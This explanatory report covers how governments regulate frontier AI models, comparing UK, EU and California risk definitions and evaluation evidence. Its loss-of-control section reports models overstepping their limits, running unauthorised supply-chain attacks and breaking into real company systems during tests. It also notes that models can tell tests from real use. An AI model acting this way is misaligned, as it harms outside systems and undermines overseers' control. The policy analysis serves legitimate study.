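# How governments regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models, and how they judge what response is proportionate

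## Frontier models and the choices open to a regulator

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, executive orders and agreements through which governments oversee the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the companies that build them. Governments single out these models because of frontier risks, which are severe, large-scale harms that the models might cause or help someone cause, such as a biological weapons attack. Nobody knows how likely most of these harms are. A government that acts anyway must choose a response and defend it as proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim, is no heavier than necessary, and is not excessive for what it achieves.

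### From training run to product

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can perform a wide range of tasks, from summarising a contract to writing software. Many researchers call it a foundation model. Programmers set up a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections between the units until the outputs are good, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Those connection strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

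The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, divides the development of general-purpose AI into six stages. The developer first collects and cleans a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, the developer refines the model with chosen examples, and with rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones, and can also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Few companies try to build a leading system from scratch because it costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

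The fourth stage turns the model into a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. Some safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, are part of the system rather than the model, so anyone who runs the model alone doesn't have them. In the last two stages, the company releases the system, then monitors its performance and updates it. Many developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. That company might use it to run a customer-service chatbot under its own name.

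The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company or person that puts it to use, though there may be others in between. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) describes an invented case in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that a British software company built on a foreign developer's foundation model. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim, and an investigation traces the problem to biased employment data. The law commonly puts liability on the last company in the chain, in this case the accountancy firm, which could hardly have found the fault itself.

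The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems, and leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide to the Act by the law firm CMS, one company can be the "provider" of a model (the Act's word for its developer) while another is the provider of the system around it. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only in some cases.

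### What makes a model a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. The UK government used nearly the same wording for its 2023 summit on AI safety. The models that qualify change over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken all of them.

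That did not make the older models any safer. California's legislators recognized this problem in their 2025 law on frontier models. Its text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day also pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed meaning of "frontier AI". Some writers reserve the term for models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, while some governments define it by the amount of computation used in training. A few critics reject the term as hype that draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

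Training compute appeals to lawmakers because they can count it. It is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, calculates that the compute used to train the most capable models rose by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024. But compute is an indirect measure of ability, and it has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation while the model is answering, neither of which is included in a count of the initial training run.

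The more direct approach is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, which regulators and companies use as evidence about risk. Testers might check whether a model can guide a novice towards making a pathogen, or whether it can break into a simulated company network. Developers also need these tests, because they do not always know what a new model can do until they try it. They commonly publish the results in a document called a system card. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

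A regulator's options also depend on how the developer releases the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access can monitor users, fix faults and withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models are often called "open source", although most are released without their training code or data. Open weights let researchers and small companies study a model they could never afford to train, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it without sending private data to anyone. They also let anyone remove the model's safeguards, including people who intend harm. The developer cannot recall copies already in circulation, so a regulator who wants to keep a dangerous model from spreading this way has to act before the weights are published.

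### Regulating the use or regulating the model

A government can regulate the development of AI models or their use. If it regulates use, health regulators oversee AI in medicine and financial regulators oversee AI in finance, under the powers they already have. Britain took this approach in 2023, when it gave its existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision. The UK government reasoned that the level of risk depends on where and how people use AI. The same model may write party invitations and sort patients by urgency, and it would be odd to hold both uses to the standard needed for sorting patients.

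Regulation by model puts duties on whoever trains the model, regardless of how customers later use it. California's law takes this approach, covering companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The British government itself came to see gaps in regulating AI only by its uses, the approach usually favored by those who object to regulating the underlying technology. No single regulator's remit fits a model with thousands of uses. A medicines regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool misreads scans, but it has little reason to ask whether the model underneath would also help someone attack a power company. The hospital that buys the tool would struggle to find such a danger, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that it couldn't remove one as the developer could, for example by changing the training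 data.

A government can combine approaches. The EU AI Act sets duties for both AI systems and models. In 2024 the UK government kept its sector regulators in charge of most AI but set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

### Forms of response, from lightest to heaviest

Voluntary commitments, in which a company promises something that the law does not require, are the lightest option. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how they assess frontier risks and what they do at each level of risk. Many of the resulting promises have an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company tightens security and restricts access. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies released their own pledges.

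A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish its safety framework or test results, or to report serious incidents to an official body. The developer still decides how much safety is enough. Bommasani and colleagues favour this kind of approach under the motto "trust but verify". They found the industry opaque in key areas and argue that better information would help officials write better rules later. They also want protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, so that the public does not depend on the company's account alone.

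Mandatory risk management goes further by regulating the company's conduct. A developer has to look for certain dangers, reduce the ones it finds and protect its model weights from theft. A regulator can conclude that it did too little. The AI Act takes this approach to the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice helps companies meet the Act's binding duties.

A government that does not want to rely on the company's own word for any of this can turn to an outside audit, in which an independent body checks whether the company complies with a given standard, such as a law, a technical norm or the company's own framework. The audit can only be as good as that standard. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues noted that no standardised external audits of safety frameworks existed.

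Requiring approval before release gives the state a veto. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points at which a regulator could hold a developer back: before training a model, before publishing its weights, and before offering access through an API. The paper takes its examples from older industries, such as the US aviation regulator's certification of aircraft. The drug regulator follows a medicine through several stages of development, which makes harmful surprises after approval less likely. Under such a regime, an AI developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release, before development began. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a regime in which only developers who accept oversight may train potentially risky models. Governments could enforce it by making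 access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part.

Like an approval regime, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for government review before a frontier model is released, but it does not let the government block the release. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess the model, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird.

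Under a prohibition, there is no licence for the developer to apply for. The ban might cover one model, a class of models or all training above a certain scale, and it can be temporary. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments". If a government imposed such a pause, it would be a temporary ban on that training.

This ranking is based on how much power the state takes, which does not always match the burden on a company. Meta's voluntary framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, commits the company to stop developing any model that reaches its "critical" level of risk. That would burden Meta far more than publishing a document. Governments also combine the forms, for instance by requiring risk management and an audit of it.

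### Main events to December 2026

- October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which addressed foundation models among much else.
- November 2023: 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act entered into force.
- January 2025: President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office.
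- September 2025: California became the first US state to regulate frontier developers directly when its governor signed SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).
- June 2026: President Trump signed the order on early government access, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- September 2026: Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

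Both federal actions of 2026 are towards the lighter end of the range of regulatory responses. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Even so, the June order was a departure for an administration that had resisted most proposals it thought would slow AI. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the change to new models, among them Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

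The most capable models have kept improving. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, the strongest public models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's AI agents have also proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Ravindran and colleagues report that the proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours.

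## What governments count as a frontier risk

British, European and Californian officials all name biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers of advanced AI, but they disagree about which harms count as frontier risks. California includes only disasters above a set number of casualties or dollars in damage, while EU law sets no such threshold and also covers harm to fundamental rights.

### Britain's three categories

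Shortly before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the UK government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, which identified risks from misuse, societal harms and loss of control. An accompanying note stated that the paper was not government policy. The paper listed labour market disruption, bias and a degraded information environment as societal harms. Misuse covered cyberattacks, influence campaigns and scientific knowledge with both peaceful and hostile uses.

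The UK government kept the three categories in its February 2024 policy paper, but renamed the last one "autonomy risks". The term covered the risk that people might hand more and more important decisions to AI, and the risk that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, might one day act to reduce human control. The government described the likelihood of these risks as "debated", but wrote that criminals were already misusing AI.

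The British categories have no minimum severity, so they cover both a biased recruitment tool and a biological weapon. They also apply to AI in general, not just frontier models. This breadth had few practical consequences, because no company's legal duties depended on the categories. The UK government treated a narrower set of risks as frontier risks when it chose the summit's agenda. It concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and pointed to bodies such as the OECD that were already working on other harms.

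### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU put its definition into law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, first defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A systemic risk then has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for frontier-level abilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
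- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model through the products that other companies build on it.

A developer can't dismiss a risk just because the harm has never happened, since a reasonably foreseeable effect is enough. But the definition sets no numerical threshold, so much depends on what "significant" means.

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an introductory passage that explains a law but creates no duties itself, gives examples of risks. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, false or discriminatory content, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

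Some of these risks do not clearly fit the legal definition, which requires a risk to be "specific to" the most advanced abilities. An employer can discriminate against job applicants with a model several years behind the frontier, or with no AI at all, so it is debatable whether bias qualifies. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code of practice that covers systemic risk, called this requirement the core of the definition.

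Their chapter deals with the difficulty by naming four risks that a developer who signs the code must always consider:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The chapter covers accidents as well as attacks. A model might make a weapon easier for a beginner to build, or make an expert's weapon worse.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
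- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation, the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. The examples it can draw on include discrimination, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and animal welfare. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, although they must write down their criteria in advance. The EU list is broad, but how much work a company does on risks beyond the four named ones depends partly on which risks the company itself identifies.

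### Catastrophic risk in California

According to ETO AGORA's copy of the law, California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident.

The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

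The legislature then made three exceptions. A developer need not count the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Lawful activity by the federal government is also exempt, as is harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

A risk has to pass all of these tests, which makes this by far the narrowest of the official definitions. The casualty figure was a political choice. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the final law's findings don't explain the casualty figure or the $1 billion. The exact figure matters less in a law that requires developers to publish documents than it would in one that let the government block a model.

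SB 53 has a second, lower threshold for events that have already happened. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and one injured person can be enough if the cause was loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights. Even if nobody is hurt, the term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

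### One attack under each definition

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to break into the computers of a group of hospitals. The gang locks the patient records and demands a ransom. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances have to drive further, and 60 patients die. Property losses are well under $1 billion.

Britain classes this as misuse. The EU's code of practice covers this kind of attack under cyber offence, and the number of deaths makes no difference. The developer would instead have to consider whether the same ability could be used to break into hundreds of networks, because a systemic risk has to be able to spread at scale. If an older model could have done this equally well, the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to frontier models.

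In California, whether the attack meets the definition depends on how closely the gang directed the model. The law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and it counts expert-level assistance only for weapons of mass destruction. If the gang's members directed the model step by step, the attack probably falls outside the definition, despite the 60 deaths. If they only named the target and left the rest to the model, the attack probably qualifies, although the law does not specify whose oversight matters or how much counts as meaningful.

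Small changes to the story move it in and out of the definitions.

| What happens | UK category | EU systemic risk | California catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang directs the model step by step; 60 die | Misuse | Yes, as cyber offence, if specific to frontier abilities | Probably not: humans supervise the attack |
| Gang names a target and the model does the rest; 60 die | Misuse | Same | Probably yes |
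| Same, but 12 die and losses are $200 million | Misuse | Same | No: below both lines |
| An agent testing another company's defences breaks into the hospitals unasked; 12 die | Autonomy | Yes, as loss of control, on the same condition | No, but probably a reportable critical safety incident |
| A patient-sorting tool ranks one ethnic group too low; 200 die over two years in many hospitals | Societal harm | Arguable: health and rights are covered, but the fault may not be specific to frontier models | No: no single incident and no listed route |

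The last case involves the most deaths, but it is the hardest to justify calling a frontier risk. It is also the one that a hospital regulator or an equality law might already cover.

### Cyberattacks

To take over a network, an attacker has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, and move from machine to machine until reaching something valuable. A model that can do one of these steps saves a skilled hacker some time. If it can do all of them in sequence, an attacker needs much less skill, and attacks may no longer involve the human supervision that keeps many of them outside California's definition.

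The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures their ability to carry out cyberattacks using "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The simulated network was small and weakly defended.

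By December the AI Security Institute had built harder ranges, and two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes that range as a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

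The attacks were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version. No security team was trying to detect and stop the intrusion, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A hospital with nobody watching its network overnight would be closer to these conditions than a bank with a round-the-clock security team. Still, these conditions don't easily explain how fast the results improved. In eight months, the best result went from three successes in ten on an easy network to twelve in twelve on a hard one.

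A second set of tests used real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on challenges rated easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. The ratings are evidently a rough guide, since Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

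OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability is close to what these tests measure. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In its preliminary evaluations of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model meets this threshold.

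Tests by a government body, an outside firm and the developer provide good evidence of what the models can do. These tests can't show how often criminals will get hold of a model without its safeguards, or how many attacks defenders will stop. Both figures are needed to estimate the expected deaths or financial losses.

### Biological weapons

A would-be attacker has to choose a pathogen, obtain materials, produce the pathogen in a laboratory and release it. AI models often answer written questions about laboratory work better than experts do. But much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people usually pick up by practice, and a written test can't measure whether a model conveys that.

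Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models. That group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to order.

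The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

That result is only limited evidence of safety, because so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval is compatible with AI users being about a quarter as likely to finish as the others, or more than two and a half times as likely.

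The partial results suggest that AI may have helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, a range that easily includes no effect.

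Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over the weeks that the models had helped them. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task.

The trial's design suits California's definition, which excludes information available in similar form elsewhere, because comparing AI users with internet users isolates the help that a model adds. The trial covers only half the question under the EU's definition, because a model could also increase the damage that a trained biologist can do, and the study included no trained biologists. Participants also didn't have to acquire or release a dangerous pathogen. The trial suggests that models from the middle of 2025 gave beginners at most modest help in the laboratory. AI has improved greatly since then, so the same may not be true of the models of December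 2026.

### Loss of control

People can lose control of a model only if it tends to do something its developer doesn't want, has the ability and access to do it, and evades oversight. Researchers have evidence on each of these conditions, although most of it comes from tests.

In September 2026, the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other programs depend on. Nobody had authorised the model to attack anything. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. No real system was involved. The institute found this behaviour more often in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier OpenAI models.

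Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

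Other organisations had similar incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). The AI Security Institute published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its routine cyber tests. After an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its network controls and monitoring.

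These incidents are the best evidence that the danger extends beyond simulations. They also depended on ordinary human error, since a correctly isolated test would have kept Claude off the internet. A model that breaks into the wrong network while pursuing its assigned task still falls short of the danger described in the EU code, which is a model that nobody can shut down.

On the facts Anthropic gave, none of its four incidents seems to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, because they involved no reported injuries and no deception of the developer. A law centered on casualties can exclude the events that would give the earliest warning.

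How much to worry about future models depends on whether today's models are harmless by disposition or just not yet able to do much damage. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The evaluation group METR examined that claim in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

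This is one group's judgement rather than a measurement. But if METR is right about the reason, the reassurance will weaken as models improve, so a regulator can't assume it holds for the next generation.

### Harms below the casualty and dollar lines

Manipulation is the only one of the EU's four named risks with no counterpart in SB 53. A model that is good at persuasion could hold millions of private conversations, adapt its arguments to each person, and change enough people's beliefs to affect an election. The EU code stresses long exchanges in which people don't notice the influence. Researchers can run randomised trials of AI and political persuasion, such as those Hong and colleagues mention, but a change of opinion in a trial doesn't show that AI could change an election result. Even if a manipulation campaign succeeded, there would be no deaths or property damage to count.

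Critics of casualty and dollar thresholds also argue that they leave out familiar harms. For example, a recruitment model used by thousands of companies might wrongly reject one in a hundred qualified applicants from a minority group. The lost wages could exceed $1 billion, but they wouldn't count under California's definition of a catastrophe, because there is no single incident and discrimination isn't on the state's list of routes to catastrophe. Job losses are left out for the same reasons. These critics say the definition directs official attention towards dramatic disasters that may never happen, rather than more common harms.

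The usual reply is that other laws deal with these harms. Britain's 2024 paper relies heavily on this argument. It points to the equality and data protection regulators for discrimination, to employment tribunals for unfair treatment at work, and to offences that Parliament had recently created or extended for election interference. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. These laws also have an advantage over any frontier rule, because they protect a rejected job applicant whether the discrimination came from the newest model, an older one or a manager.

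The reply is good but incomplete for discrimination. As in the case of the accountancy firm, equality law is hard to apply to the company that built the faulty model. The UK government also warned that one flaw in a general-purpose model could produce biased decisions in healthcare and recruitment at the same time. This is a reason to give somebody authority over the developer, but not necessarily to count bias as a catastrophe, since ordinary equality law could be extended to cover developers.

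Existing law does much less about job loss. The UK government found it hard to predict how AI would change the labour market, and it responded mostly by funding training, including £290 million for AI skills since 2018. A frontier safety law would not help much either. A model that replaces a company's bookkeepers is working as intended, so testing it for dangerous abilities would not prevent the job losses. Taxes, benefits and training are better suited to the problem, so the omission of job loss from SB 53 is fairly easy to defend.

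Another argument for a short list is practical. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the AI companies examined reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. A company that doesn't yet test properly for the worst harms may do no better at it with twenty more topics to cover. The EU partly addresses this concern by naming four core risks and requiring developers to look for others, but this leaves the rest of the list to the developer's judgement.

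The single-incident rule is harder to defend. Suppose a model, acting alone each time, carries out 1,000 ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each. The total is $5 billion, five times California's $1 billion threshold, and every attack is the kind of conduct the law lists. But each attack falls far below the threshold, so unless they count together as one incident, the developer has no catastrophic risk to assess. Criminal law applies to the attackers, if the police can find them, but it does not require the developer to look for the danger beforehand.

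## Why rules are aimed at developers and not only at uses

The UK government argued for duties on developers in its February 2024 policy paper. It wanted to keep regulating most AI by use, but said this approach leaves a gap around the most capable general-purpose models.

### The regulatory gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- One general-purpose model can underlie products in many sectors, so a single flaw in it can cause harm in all of them.
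- No regulator's remit covers the model as a whole.
- Regulators mostly apply existing law to the companies that deploy AI, and those companies often can't find, assess or fix a flaw in the underlying model.
- Therefore, new duties on developers may deal with these risks more effectively.

The government was right to write "may", because the premises show only that there is a gap. The conclusion also depends on developers being able to find and fix problems that deployers can't. That is plausible for biased training data, but critics deny that it is true for many kinds of misuse.

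The government listed regulators whose remits already let them act against developers, though each can only examine issues within its own subject. The Information Commissioner's Office has enforced data protection law against organisations whose AI systems process personal data. The competition authority considers that competition and consumer law applies to developers as well as deployers. The medicines regulator can order an unsafe medical device off the market.

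Part of the gap comes from a shortage of money. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper, found that many regulators lacked resources, powers and technical expertise, and that some fields, such as educational technology, had no regulator at all. The government had then set aside £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) until the end of the decade. More money would help each regulator do its present job, but it wouldn't make anyone responsible for risks that none of those jobs cover. The paper therefore supported a narrow bill on frontier safety, provided the government also strengthened the sector regulators.

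The argument applies only to general models, although a specialised model, such as one for designing proteins, might be more useful to a bioterrorist than a chatbot. The government thought an existing regulator was more likely to cover a specialised system than a general one, and put off deciding whether specialised systems needed their own rules.

### The recruitment case

The government illustrated the problem with the invented recruitment case described earlier. In it, Count Your Pennies Ltd, an accountancy firm that gets its software from Quantum Talent Technologies, rejects an applicant called Ms Smith.

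Ms Smith's claim is against Count Your Pennies, the last company in the chain. A court could hold Quantum Talent liable only in limited circumstances: if equality law treated it as an agent of Count Your Pennies, if a contract required it to follow equality law, or if it had breached a duty of care and caused foreseeable damage. The foreign developer of the underlying model would be even harder to hold liable, since some British laws apply only to companies based in the UK. Data protection law does apply, but the government's example of a company that the Information Commissioner could pursue is also Count Your Pennies.

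Suppose the firm compensates Ms Smith and cancels the tool. The developer loses almost nothing and might never hear of the case. If 300 other employers use software built on the same model, each can make the same mistake and face its own claim, and none of them can correct the training data. The government also feared that companies would avoid AI altogether if they had to pay for faults they couldn't see. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the difficulty of reaching the right companies could unduly burden smaller ones.

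Contracts could solve some of this. Count Your Pennies could insist that Quantum Talent cover its losses, and Quantum Talent could ask the same of the developer. A large bank might get such terms, but a small accountancy firm probably wouldn't.

The story is weaker as an argument for frontier rules. Investigators in the story trace the bias to the developer's data, but doing so may be much harder in practice. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how anyone would tell a problem with the model from a mistake by the company deploying it. The story could also happen with a less capable model, so it supports changing how the law divides liability along the supply chain for models of every size.

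### Who pays for a catastrophe

Courts cannot make a developer pay for damage that exceeds what the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker substitute for regulation when the possible damage is that large. Most of the cost of a catastrophe would be what economists call an externality, meaning it would fall on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets is considering a $1 billion precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution saves society $5 billion on average (1% of $500 billion), so it is well worth taking. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so its own average saving is at most $0.5 billion. A company that considers only its own money will skip the precaution, even if the courts work perfectly.

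The figures are invented, but people in the industry talk about losses on this scale. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a worry rather than a measured probability, but the economic argument depends only on such a loss being possible.

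Compulsory insurance could in theory make developers pay for the risk in advance. Lorica finds the idea interesting but doubts that insurers could price a danger with so little history.

The externality argument is much weaker for ordinary harms. A developer can afford to compensate Ms Smith, so the obstacle in that case is a liability rule that legislators could change. Externalities can also be positive. If a new model helps researchers find a drug, most of the benefit goes to patients rather than to the developer, so a rule that delays the model also delays a benefit to outsiders.

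### Why one company won't slow down alone

Even a developer that cares about outsiders has to consider its rivals. Suppose two companies each have a new model and can either release it now or test it for three more months. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one tests, it loses its customers and gets 0, while its rival gets 4. If both release now, each gets 1, because they split the market and share the risk of a disaster that would damage the whole industry.

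Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't release, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. So both release and get 1, although each would get 3 if neither released. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to the frontier companies. A rule that binds both companies gets each of them 3, an outcome that neither could bring about alone.

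In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers described the companies' position in much the same way when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want someone neutral to verify any slowdown and hold them all to the same rules.

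Competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and its rivals copy the practice to attract staff. But Amodei also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and proposes legislation in the same essay. Companies sometimes stop on their own. OpenAI paused training after security incidents in July and September 2026, though a short pause to repair a network is a much smaller setback than falling a generation behind.

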